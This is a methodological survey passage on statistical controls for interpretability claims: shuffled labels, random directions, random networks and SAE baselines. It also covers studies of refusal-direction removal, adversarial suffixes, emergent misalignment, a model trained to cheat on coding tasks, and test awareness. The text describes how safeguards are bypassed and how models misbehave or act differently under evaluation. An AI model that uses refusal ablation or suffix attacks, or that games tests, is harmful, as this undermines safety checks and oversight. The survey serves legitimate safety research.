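Even so, random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, 26.5% of the original effect. More than a quarter of the improvement therefore seems to come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

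Luo and colleagues also grouped all 960 controls by their cosine with the original direction:

| Average cosine with the original | Effect, as a share of the original's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Directions with a cosine of 0.30 to the original have only 9% of their squared length along it, yet they had 73% of its effect, well above the 95th percentile for random directions. Many different directions would therefore have passed the random-direction test, so passing it can't show that the researchers have found *the* direction for sycophancy. The groups mix three kinds of control that also differ in other ways, and the figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

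The average effect also obscures some harm, since steering lowered the score by 1.5 or more on seven of the 128 questions. The full test also required the direction to do better than the three controls on its worst-affected questions, and the direction failed this part against all of them. Luo and colleagues don't know how likely this part is to detect a real difference, so they treat the result as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence against it.

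### Why shuffled labels keep much of the original direction

A difference-in-means direction is the average of the pair differences **d**ᵢ. Swapping the two labels in a pair reverses its difference, so shuffling the labels means averaging the same differences with random signs. The differences then mostly cancel, so their average is short, but it can still point along the original direction.

In the extreme case, all 128 pairs have the same difference. If a coin flip decides the sign of each one, one sign typically outnumbers the other by about 11, so the average shrinks to about 9% of its original length. It still lies on the same line, so rescaling it to the original strength gives either the original vector or its exact opposite.

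Real differences agree only partly. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine between a shuffled direction and the original is roughly

A = (root mean square of **d**ᵢ·**u**) / (root mean square of ‖**d**ᵢ‖)

where **u** is the original direction at length one. Suppose each difference is 10 units long, with 6 units along **u** and 8 units in some unrelated direction at right angles to it. With 100 pairs, the shuffled average is typically 1 unit long, of which about 0.6 lies along **u**. With 10,000 pairs the lengths are 0.1 and 0.06. The ratio is 0.6 in both cases, so collecting more pairs doesn't help.

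In the sycophancy experiment, A was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. Among the shuffled directions, the correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94. The four that exceeded the original effect had cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80 with the original direction, so they were nearly copies of it. The same thing happened in all 21 sets of pair differences that Luo and colleagues examined (seven layers for each of three combinations of model and behaviour), with standard deviations from 0.44 to 0.92. All the models were from the Qwen family.

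The p-value is valid even when the shuffled directions are similar to one another. The test assumes that if the labels meant nothing, each pair could just as well have had them the other way round. The real labelling would then be one more random draw, and it would rank among the top 1% only 1% of the time, however similar the draws are. But the similarity makes the test less able to detect a real concept. If every pair had the same difference, about half the shuffled directions would equal the original exactly, and p would be about 0.5 even though every example supports the concept. A pass is therefore still informative, but a direction may fail only because the control contained near-copies of it.

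Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines alongside any result of this kind. Researchers can compute both from the stored activations without running the model again.

Labels can also track something besides the named concept. In the sycophancy pairs, the sycophantic answer always began with "Yes" and the non-sycophantic one with "No". Shuffling the labels therefore scrambled both the concept and the word, so even a clear pass could not have shown which of the two the direction represented. Gao and colleagues' direction for social norms, which mostly controlled the answer letter, might also have passed such a test.

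Luo and colleagues used a different shuffle in a later experiment, with eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs. Any part that is the same in every difference then cancels completely. But this shuffle can no longer produce the real labelling, in which every sign is positive, so the simple argument for the p-value doesn't apply. With this control, directions for switching from English to French passed the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a direction for removing toxic language passed only in DeepSeek. A slight departure from the assumption about labels could have undone all three passes.

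In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), difference-in-means directions improved the target behaviour by an average of 0.124 across 109 steering settings, while random, shuffled-label and KL-matched controls all averaged close to zero. This is compatible with the sycophancy result. Even if every shuffled direction were nearly parallel to the original, half would point backwards, so their effects would average close to zero. The more informative comparison is with the largest control effects. With only 20 directions per control, the smallest possible p-value in any one setting is 1/21, or 0.048. The averages are still evidence that difference-in-means directions have an effect that a typical push of the same size doesn't.

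### When the examples disagree

The agreement that lets shuffled directions resemble the original also determines how long the original is before rescaling. If n differences all have length L and an average cosine of c with one another, the length of their mean is

L × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)c)

With 250 pairs whose differences each have length L, an average cosine of 0.36 between the differences gives a mean difference of length about 0.60L, and an average cosine of 0.04 gives 0.21L. If the differences share no common direction, the mean still has length 0.06L from noise alone. A small mean shift can therefore come from large individual shifts in different directions. Scaling the mean to length one removes this information, so a direction made of noise looks as large as any other.

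*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared individual activation differences with their mean for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, such as a preference for small immediate rewards. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the individual differences were unusually long relative to their mean. Agreement between the individual differences and the mean direction also predicted how well steering worked on new questions. On average across behaviours, steering moved about a third of answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% for the best behaviour to 50% for the worst.

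The thesis also checked how many pairs a stable direction needs. For most behaviours, a direction built from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with one built from 500. The 100 pairs were among the 500, so the overlap alone would give a cosine of √(100/500), or 0.45, even if the differences had nothing in common. A value of 0.9 is well above this null baseline, but a cosine of 0.5 would have been almost no evidence of a stable direction.

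Researchers can also compare the lengths of the shuffled directions with that of the original, instead of rescaling the shuffled directions and steering with them. In the earlier example, with 6 of 10 units along the common direction and 100 pairs, the original mean is about 6 units long and a typical shuffled one is about 1. The labels clearly matter, but steering with the rescaled directions might well fail to show it, because their typical cosine would be 0.6. Comparing lengths shows whether the examples have anything in common, but not whether the labels stand for sycophancy or for the word "No".

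### Shuffled labels for SAE features

For SAE features, the shuffle reassigns labels among whole texts. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B introspective questions such as "What fascinates you?" and practical ones such as how to change a tyre. They compared 1,633 introspective answers containing words like "consciousness" with 1,994 practical answers. For each of about 32,000 features, they computed the difference in mean activation between the two groups. The largest was 31.55.

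They then divided the same texts at random into groups of the original sizes, 200 times, and recorded the largest difference across all features each time. These largest differences averaged 1.43, and 95% of them lay between 0.60 and 3.34. None came near the observed 31.55, which gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005. Taking the maximum over all features in every shuffle also corrects for multiple comparisons. The feature the study later examines most closely had a difference of 11.87, also well above the null range.

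Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen considered dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the differences across features, but the result was larger for shuffled labels than for real ones. Suppose the largest real difference is 30 and the standard deviation is 1, which gives a ratio of 30. After shuffling, the largest difference might be 1.4 and the standard deviation 0.03, which gives a ratio of 47. As with steering directions, rescaling inflates the noise that remains after shuffling.

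The ratio of 22 makes the result look stronger than it is, for two reasons. First, the texts are answers to 20 introspective and 20 practical prompts, with up to 100 answers per prompt, and answers to the same prompt resemble one another. Shuffling individual answers breaks up these clusters, so the null range is probably too narrow. Keeping all the answers to a prompt together when shuffling would be a stricter test. Second, the introspective group contained only answers with certain philosophical words, so any feature that responds to those words was bound to differ between the groups.

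A feature can pass the test by a wide margin and still have the wrong name. One feature in Gemma-2-2B was most active on disclaimers such as "As a large language model". Steering against it reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, as expected from its label. But the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, and the text remained fluent. The label describes when the feature is active, but no one would have expected the shift to "we" from it.

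### A proposed standard of evidence

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a fixed rule for deciding when an effect can be attributed to a named variable. The test case is a multiple-choice question with a misleading cue, a sentence saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. The cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the cue. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind the explanation still uses information about which option the cue had named.

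Eftekharizadeh fitted directions for the named option and either erased the activation's component along them or replaced it with its value under a different cue. The effect on the explanation's next-token probabilities was measured on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue. A direction meets the standard if all of these hold:

- The 95% interval for its own effect excludes zero.
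- The control's effect is less than half as large, even at the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio.
- The 95% interval for the control's effect lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

The study applied the rule with a covariance-matched control and a shuffled-label control. For the second, it randomly relabeled each example's options and refitted the directions.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions accounted for 95% of the variance in how activations differed between cues. Erasing the component along them had an effect of 0.0028, the largest in the study and significantly larger than the effect of the covariance-matched control in all three repetitions. The shuffled-label directions reproduced 61% to 76% of this effect, so a researcher who used only the covariance-matched control would have reported a direction specific to the cue without seeing how much of the effect remained when the labels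 were shuffled.

The retained alignment that Luo and colleagues found could be part of the reason. Erasing a component has the same result whichever way the direction points, so a shuffled direction that points opposite to the original erases the same component as one that points the same way. Publishing the cosines between the shuffled and original directions would help settle this. The cue also introduces a confound that shuffling the option labels doesn't remove. The explanation always concerned the option the original cue named, so changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer.

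Every control in every model passed the third condition, but its limit of 0.10 is about 35 times the largest effect measured in these experiments, so passing it shows little. A limit set relative to the expected effect sizes would be more useful.

Eftekharizadeh also checked how much each intervention changed the activations. Removing one unit-length direction can change an activation much more than removing another, because the activation may have a large component along the first and almost none along the second. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled-label edits were 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the original ones, so that comparison is fair. The covariance-matched edits were about 1.9 times as large as the originals.

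This check undermined the only result that met the standard. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the component had an effect of 0.00047, and both controls had much smaller effects. But the shuffled-label edits were only about 37% as large as the original ones, and the covariance-matched edits about 8%. If effects are proportional to edit size, a shuffled-label control as potent per unit as the original would have produced only about 37% of the effect, well under the limit of half. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass without changing the rule, but adds that the difference in edit size prevents a clean causal reading.

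Failing this standard means only that the effect has not been established, and work on erasing directions shows why we shouldn't conclude more. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models on tasks such as tracking nested brackets, then removed the direction that a linear classifier (a probe) had used to read the answer from the activations. In every case tested, a new probe trained after the removal was as accurate as the first, because the information was still present in other directions. In one model, accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after.

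Jiang then removed one direction after another until probes did no better than chance, and compared the effect with that of removing equally large random sets of directions. In two pretrained models, removing the probe directions lowered relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing the random sets lowered it by less than 3%. Testing only one direction would have missed most of this effect. In one of these models, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy by 0.02%, which looked like proof that the model didn't use the information at all.

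### Controls that test the name itself

A direction can have a much larger effect than a random direction but no larger an effect than directions for other concepts. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with function vectors, which are extracted from examples of a task and added to the activations to make the model perform it. In the Llama model, the vector for the target task had an effect of 0.824, while four comparison directions of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In the Qwen model, the target vector had an effect of 0.544, while three structured comparison directions had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. A random direction had an effect of only 0.175, so using it as the sole control would have suggested that the target vector's effect was specific to the task.

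Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made a similar comparison with SAE features. Suppressing three features linked to philosophical language made Qwen3-1.7B fill recipes and repair instructions with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that distorted the activations about as much did this in 6 of 2,400 answers. The researchers then suppressed five other sets of three features, chosen because they were active on practical answers and unrelated to philosophy. None of the 360 resulting answers contained the codes, although many broke down in other ways, such as endless repetition. By some measures the unrelated sets caused more damage, so the three philosophical features differed in the kind of damage they caused rather than the amount.

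Sometimes you can test whether a direction fits its name by keeping the direction and changing the prompts. Luo and colleagues took directions meant to make models more truthful when a user is wrong and tested them on 64 facts, using one prompt per fact where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. They used two models and two ways of scoring the answers. In all four combinations, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is what a study of sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered that score when the user was right. In those three cases, the directions seem to make the model contradict the user, which a comparison with random directions would not have revealed.

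## Tests on untrained networks and random feature dictionaries

Random directions and shuffled labels test a single direction at a time. A broader check is to repeat the whole analysis on a system that has learned nothing relevant, such as a network with random weights or a trained network whose feature dictionary has been replaced with a random one. If the finding still appears, it is not by itself evidence of anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such a finding a "dead salmon".

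### Findings in networks with random weights

The paper's simplest example is a BERT model with random weights, run on 300 sentences from film reviews. The researchers averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, split them into principal components at every layer, and correlated each component with whether the review was positive. Some of these correlations were significant at the 5% level. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these weak correlations to remain significant after a correction.

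Other findings beat chance by a wide margin and remain significant after any statistical correction, but a network with random weights produces them too. In such a network, "awful" still has the same embedding every time it occurs, and "wonderful" has a different one, so a probe can learn to tell them apart. The probe's success comes from the words themselves, not from anything the network learned.

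To catch these cases, the paper repeats the analysis on 100 randomised copies of the network and computes a p-value from them. In this test, no layer of BERT beat its random copies at predicting sentiment, and only the middle layers beat them at predicting parts of speech. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information, because much of that information is available from the word itself and survives a pass through random layers.

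A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The copies kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and the random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer. The paper describes the trained layers as only a slight improvement on the random ones, although the trained model's final layers beat the random copies by about 25 standard deviations. The trained layers could explain at most 100% of the variance, about 62 percentage points more than the random ones, so one standard deviation was at most about 2.5 points.

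The same approach works for activation shifts. Researchers can run both prompts through the random copies and measure how far the activations move, which shows how much of the shift the change in wording produces without any learning. Keeping the trained embeddings, as in the geography test, narrows the comparison to what the later layers add. A relative distance is safer because random weights can change the length of the activations. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random. This can test claims about individual neurons, but not whether a shift is large, because a rotation preserves all lengths and angles.

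### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the check to sparse autoencoders. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each:

- one with all weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
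- one with the weights redrawn in the same way except for the trained embeddings and output weights
- the model as it was before its first training step

As a control, they also ran the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by fresh random noise, so the same token got a different vector each time it appeared.

A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then used only that description to judge whether marked tokens in texts activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions, while the control scored close to chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Earlier studies of a one-layer transformer and of models trained on chess games had also found clear differences between trained and random versions.

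The features were different, however. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spread across tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract patterns. Features in the random versions generally had lower entropy and didn't become more complex in later layers.

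A simple check on a feature that seems to show test awareness is to see which tokens activate it. If it is active only on the token "test", an untrained network could have a similar feature, even if the feature's description is accurate.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the dictionary instead. One baseline froze the decoder vectors at random values, and another did the same with the encoder vectors, which determine when each feature is active. In a third, the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder vector could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

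The comparison also covered three measures besides reconstruction. Interpretability is how accurately a language model can predict from a feature's description whether the feature is active. Sparse probing is how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a profession. Causal editing is how well swapping features changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The frozen baselines and trained SAEs scored 0.87 and 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing.

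These figures use the best baseline for each task, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every task. The table gives results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
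| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across two SAE designs and three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per dictionary, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good. The probing test is also noisy. Chanin found that two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, and 0.69 and 0.72 differ by only 0.03.

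An edit that does nothing should get an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on the probing test, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the corresponding trained SAE. The trained SAEs at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B also scored about 0.51, so only the layer 12 results provide much evidence about editing.

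The soft-frozen decoder, the baseline that did best on editing and interpretability, is also far from random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that value. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations above the mean for a random direction. The baseline's encoder was also free to learn, so training could shape when features are active, which the interpretability score measures.

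The frozen encoder is therefore the most relevant baseline for claims about feature names. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, so training matters a great deal. But those features received fairly accurate descriptions even though their encoder vectors were random, so a description that scores 0.7 is weak evidence that the model itself uses the concept.

### How many known features SAEs recover

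Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine above 0.8 with it. Their February 2026 preprint reported that SAEs recovered only 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. Of the two designs tested in the main experiment, one recovered 297 features (9%) and the other 225 (7%).

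The version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, is more careful than the preprint. It reports recovery of 7–9% for three of four designs. The exception, TopK, also did best on a second artificial benchmark, where its average best match with the true features was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. The preprint's abstract suggested that current SAEs don't reliably decompose a model's mechanisms, while the ICML abstract says only that current metrics can't certify that they do.

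The researchers think TopK's advantage is an artefact of the artificial data, because partly frozen TopK dictionaries scored nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma's activations. But they also argue that these metrics can't detect whether an SAE has recovered the right features. If that's true, their conclusion doesn't follow, because TopK might recover more features in real models without scoring any better.

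Almost all the features that the weaker designs recovered were among the most frequent, so these designs would probably miss the rare features that matter in safety research.

### What a random dictionary can detect

A random dictionary can register a real change in activations. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, shows how to build one. About half of all random directions have a positive reading on any token, so the study keeps only the 24 strongest, the same number it keeps for its sparse autoencoder (SAE).

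Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 random directions, and the 15 with the highest readings count as active. If an edit rotates the activation by 8° (a cosine of 0.99), about 12 of the 15 stay active on average, which gives a Jaccard overlap of about 0.68. A rotation of 26° (a cosine of 0.90) leaves six or seven active, for an overlap of about 0.28. The overlap keeps falling as the angle grows, so counting the random features that stay active measures the angle indirectly.

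A change in which features are active is evidence that the activation moved, but not that the features are labeled correctly. The shift that Chen and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning also appeared along random directions. This made the shift more credible, but it also means that finding the shift did not validate the feature labels.

To justify a feature's name, researchers have to show that the feature does something a random one can't. For example, they could test whether a "test awareness" feature identifies new test prompts better than the best feature in a random dictionary of the same size. They should use the same search to choose both features, because some of the 16,384 random features will match the prompts by luck. In *SAE-Audit*, the random dictionary scored lower than the SAE when both used the same number of features, so trained features can pass such a comparison.

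Measures of agreement between dictionaries also need a random baseline. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) compared SAEs trained with different seeds by the average cosine similarity between each feature and its closest match in the other SAE. For a small model trained on arithmetic, this average reached 0.73 after long training. That was 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries, which implies a baseline of about 0.30.

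### How SAE researchers replied

Several people who work on SAEs responded to Heap and colleagues in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. They mostly accepted the results but blamed the evaluation for them. One pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to describe, and that all three random-network features in the paper's appendix were single-token features. Another quoted a 2023 Anthropic study that had trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. Its researchers found many single-token features but couldn't make sense of the others.

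The entropy results support this reply, and Heap and colleagues seem to have moved towards it. Their original title said that SAEs can interpret randomly initialised transformers, while the current one is about the metrics. Another reply is that random networks lack features for a token's position in the text. This is less convincing as a general rule, because some models add a fixed vector for each position, which marks the position even if the weights are random.

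Training time could also explain part of Korznikov and colleagues' results. They found that one SAE's explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder vectors had hardly moved from their random starting values. *Timescale Separation* likewise found that dictionaries from different seeds kept becoming more alike long after reconstruction had levelled off. An SAE that reconstructs well may need more training before its features are reproducible.

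Chanin's audit gives further reason to think the metrics are at fault. On two of the six benchmarks, scores fell under some settings as the SAE trained. But if a benchmark can't distinguish trained dictionaries from partly random ones, SAE proponents can't use it to show that SAEs work either. Korznikov and colleagues say that their results should not be taken as a judgment against SAEs. They recommend training the three frozen baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap between the design and the baselines on each metric.

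### Claims these controls cannot test

If a shift is larger in a trained model than in a random network, that shows it depends on training. But training also teaches a model about topic, tone and format, so a shift caused by a safety-test announcement could pass this control easily even if it had nothing to do with test awareness. The control also can't replace repeated training runs when comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one, because both have learned far more than a random network. It can't show whether a shift affects behaviour either, since a random network has no sensible behaviour to change.

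Comparison with a random network also can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit. *Dead Salmons* gives the example of a network in which two components each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. An explanation that mentions only the first component predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only the second. Both would beat a random network. To tell them apart, researchers have to intervene on one component and see whether the output changes.

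It is hard to test whether a dictionary has found the right features in an ordinary model, because nobody knows what those features are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple stories, with a design that pushes individual neurons to specialise, so that they could compare learned features with the neurons directly. Transcoders, which learn to predict a component's output from its input, matched the neurons with 52.6% higher cosine similarity than SAEs did. This ranking may not hold for models whose neurons don't specialise.

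## How published safety studies decided that a shift was meaningful

Researchers can't easily run every control described so far in a single safety study, so they need a rule for deciding which shifts to report. This section compares eight published rules from well-known or recent work on refusal, personas, test awareness and attacks. The eight are not a representative sample, so the comparison doesn't show how common any practice is.

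The oldest of these studies is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues removed one direction from the activations of 13 chat models. The models then answered harmful requests that they had refused before. Two other studies concern emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI linked emergent misalignment to SAE features for unpleasant characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) follows up with a similar search.

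Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, gives one rule for finding features related to test awareness and another for steering against them. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied test awareness in six smaller models. The last two rules are more general. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses the shift in a model's activations to try to work out what it was trained on, and Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MECHAUDIT-40*, measured how far attacks move a model's activations.

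| Result | Quantity measured | Comparison | Cut-off | Fixed beforehand? | Baselines reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction (Arditi and colleagues) | Refusals after removing or adding a direction | Harmful and harmless requests | Lowest refusal score, subject to three conditions | Same rule for 13 models | Random text of equal length, in one model |
| Persona features (Wang and colleagues) | Rise in each feature, then misaligned answers under steering | Model before fine-tuning, and models trained on correct data | Top 1,000 of 2.1 million, then 40, then 10 | Not stated | Three training seeds for the misalignment scores |
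| Persona features, follow-up (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*) | Rise or fall in each feature | Fine-tuning on the same subject | Top 200 in each direction, then a choice by hand | Same number for every subject | Effect of the subject cancels out |
| Test-awareness features (Anthropic) | Rise in each feature during training | Early and final versions of the model | Top 10 per dataset, then the most notable | Not stated | Ordinary documents and random chat prompts |
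| Steering against test awareness (Anthropic) | Misaligned actions | Model without steering | None stated | No, strengths tuned ad hoc | Ten random SAE features of equal length |
| Test awareness and model size (Singh and Chaudhary) | Whether the model still calls a prompt a test | Steering, rewriting the prompt, or both | Four best layers | Layers chosen on validation data, same strength for all models | None in the main comparison |
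| Traces of fine-tuning (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*) | Words related to the training data | Average activations of each model | None for size | Same layer and tokens for all models | Unsteered answers, and investigators without the activations |
| Distances under attack (Guo and colleagues) | Cosine and relative distance | Clean prompt for the same task | None for size | Same measures for all attacks | Matched clean prompts |

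Using the same rule for every model limits how far researchers can adjust it to suit each result, but doesn't show that they chose the rule before seeing any data.

The rules are of several kinds, and some studies combine them:

- Top-ranked features. Both persona studies and Anthropic's search for test-awareness features rank features by how much they moved and keep the first few.
- Best layer or direction on validation data. Arditi and colleagues and Singh and Chaudhary score the candidates on separate prompts.
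- Behavioural effect. Arditi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues require that changing the activations changes what the model does.
- Comparison with random vectors. Anthropic does this for steering.
- Statistical significance. None of the eight rules sets a p-value, whereas the study of refusal in tool-using models ranked its harm direction against 400 random ones.
- No stated rule. Anthropic picked the "most notable" of the top-ranked features, and Guo and colleagues define their distances without attaching a cut-off.

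The study of fine-tuning traces fits none of these, because it asks whether someone can learn about the training from the shift.

A cut-off matters most when the conclusion is a list or a count, such as the ten features that control misalignment. It matters less when researchers then change the activations and see the behaviour change on new prompts, because they used the cut-off only to choose which candidate to test.

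### The refusal direction and its conditions

Arditi and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They did this at every layer and at each token of the chat template that follows the request, which gave at least 160 candidates for Llama-3 8B. They then scored each candidate on 32 further requests of each kind, using the log-odds of a refusal:

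refusal score = log(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the total probability of the tokens that usually begin the model's refusals, such as the "I" in "I cannot". A score of 0 means that P is 0.5.

The selected direction was the one whose removal gave the lowest average score on harmful requests, among candidates that met three conditions. Adding the direction had to raise the average score on harmless requests above 0. Removing it had to change the next-token probabilities on harmless requests by a KL divergence of less than 0.1. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because removing a direction close to the output might simply stop the model from writing "I".

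Removing the chosen directions lowered the scores on harmful requests to between −4.2 and −14.4, or probabilities of about 1.4% and 0.00005%. Some directions only narrowly met the other conditions. In Llama-3 70B, adding the direction gave harmless requests a score of only 0.126, or a probability of 53%. With a KL limit of 0.05 instead of 0.1, eight of the 13 directions would have failed.

Stricter limits would therefore have changed which directions the paper reports, but probably not its main claim that each model has at least one direction with these effects, since the next-best direction may have been nearly as good. Arditi and colleagues tested the chosen directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The prompts for finding, choosing and testing a direction did not overlap, so the search can't explain the result. Arditi and colleagues describe the paper as more of an existence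 proof than a careful study of how best to find such a direction.

The KL condition also serves as a control, because a direction that damaged the model in general would have failed it. The main text doesn't compare the selected directions with random ones, though uniformly random directions would have been a weak comparison. A harder test would build 160 candidates from shuffled labels and select from them in the same way.

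The paper does include a length-matched control in a later experiment. An adversarial suffix is a string of odd-looking text that makes a model answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. In Qwen 1.8B, activations for 128 harmful requests pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and they still did when random text of the same length as the suffix was added. With the adversarial suffix, they closely resembled activations for harmless requests. The control shows that not just any added text has this effect, but the experiment covers only one suffix in one model.

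The effect on behaviour also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. With the refusal direction removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of the harmful requests in one benchmark under its default system prompt and 79.9% without a system prompt. Across 12 system prompts, its compliance averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while Qwen 7B's averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. A single behavioural score can therefore leave out a lot of variation, even when the causal test is sound.

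The causal test also doesn't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might stand for harm or danger instead of refusal. Keeping only the best candidate also can't show that there is just one such direction, because that rule always returns exactly one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals caused by a lack of ability or an unclear request. Steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) cites other work that found families of directions that can control refusal, and a study that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusing.

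### How long the list of persona features should be

Wang and colleagues looked for features that became more active when fine-tuning made GPT-4o misaligned. Their SAE had 2.1 million features, of which 64 were active at each token. The search had several steps:

1. Measure each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning.
2. Rank the features by their average rise in nine misaligned models, and keep the first 1,000.
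3. Add each of these to the original model at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and keep the 40 that produce the most misaligned behaviour.
4. Try 15 strengths for each of the 40, and use the highest one that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent.
5. Report the ten features with the strongest effect.

The paper numbers features by their rank, so readers can see what other cut-offs would have done. The final ten were ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. Keeping 500 features in the second step instead of 1,000 would have lost one of them, and keeping 200 would have lost six. But the four that steer the model most strongly are the first four on this list, a "toxic persona" feature and three features for sarcasm, so either change would have removed only weaker features and left the main finding intact. Nobody tested the features below rank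 1,000, some of which might steer the model just as well.

A second ranking used activations on the fine-tuning examples instead of the test prompts. The same four features ranked 45th, 47th, 58th and 73rd, while two of the other six fell out of the top 1,000. This ranking is closer to a real audit, where people may not yet have a test that reveals the problem.

The steering results don't depend on the ranking. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. The coherence limit is also sensible, because it compares features at a similar level of damage instead of at equal length. However, the steering procedure doesn't include randomly chosen features. If ten of 1,000 random features had steered equally well, the selected features would still have their effects, but the rise during fine-tuning would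 have been a poor guide to which features could steer the model.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct answers in the same subjects, which helps distinguish the effects of misalignment from those of subject and format. Among the models they compared, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest. Some separation was expected, because the researchers had found the feature by its rise in many of the same models.

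Results from other models are a better test, and they are mixed. The feature was more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests. The feature was not very active in models trained on human-written data, even though some of them scored as misaligned. Wang and colleagues think those scores mostly reflect garbled answers.

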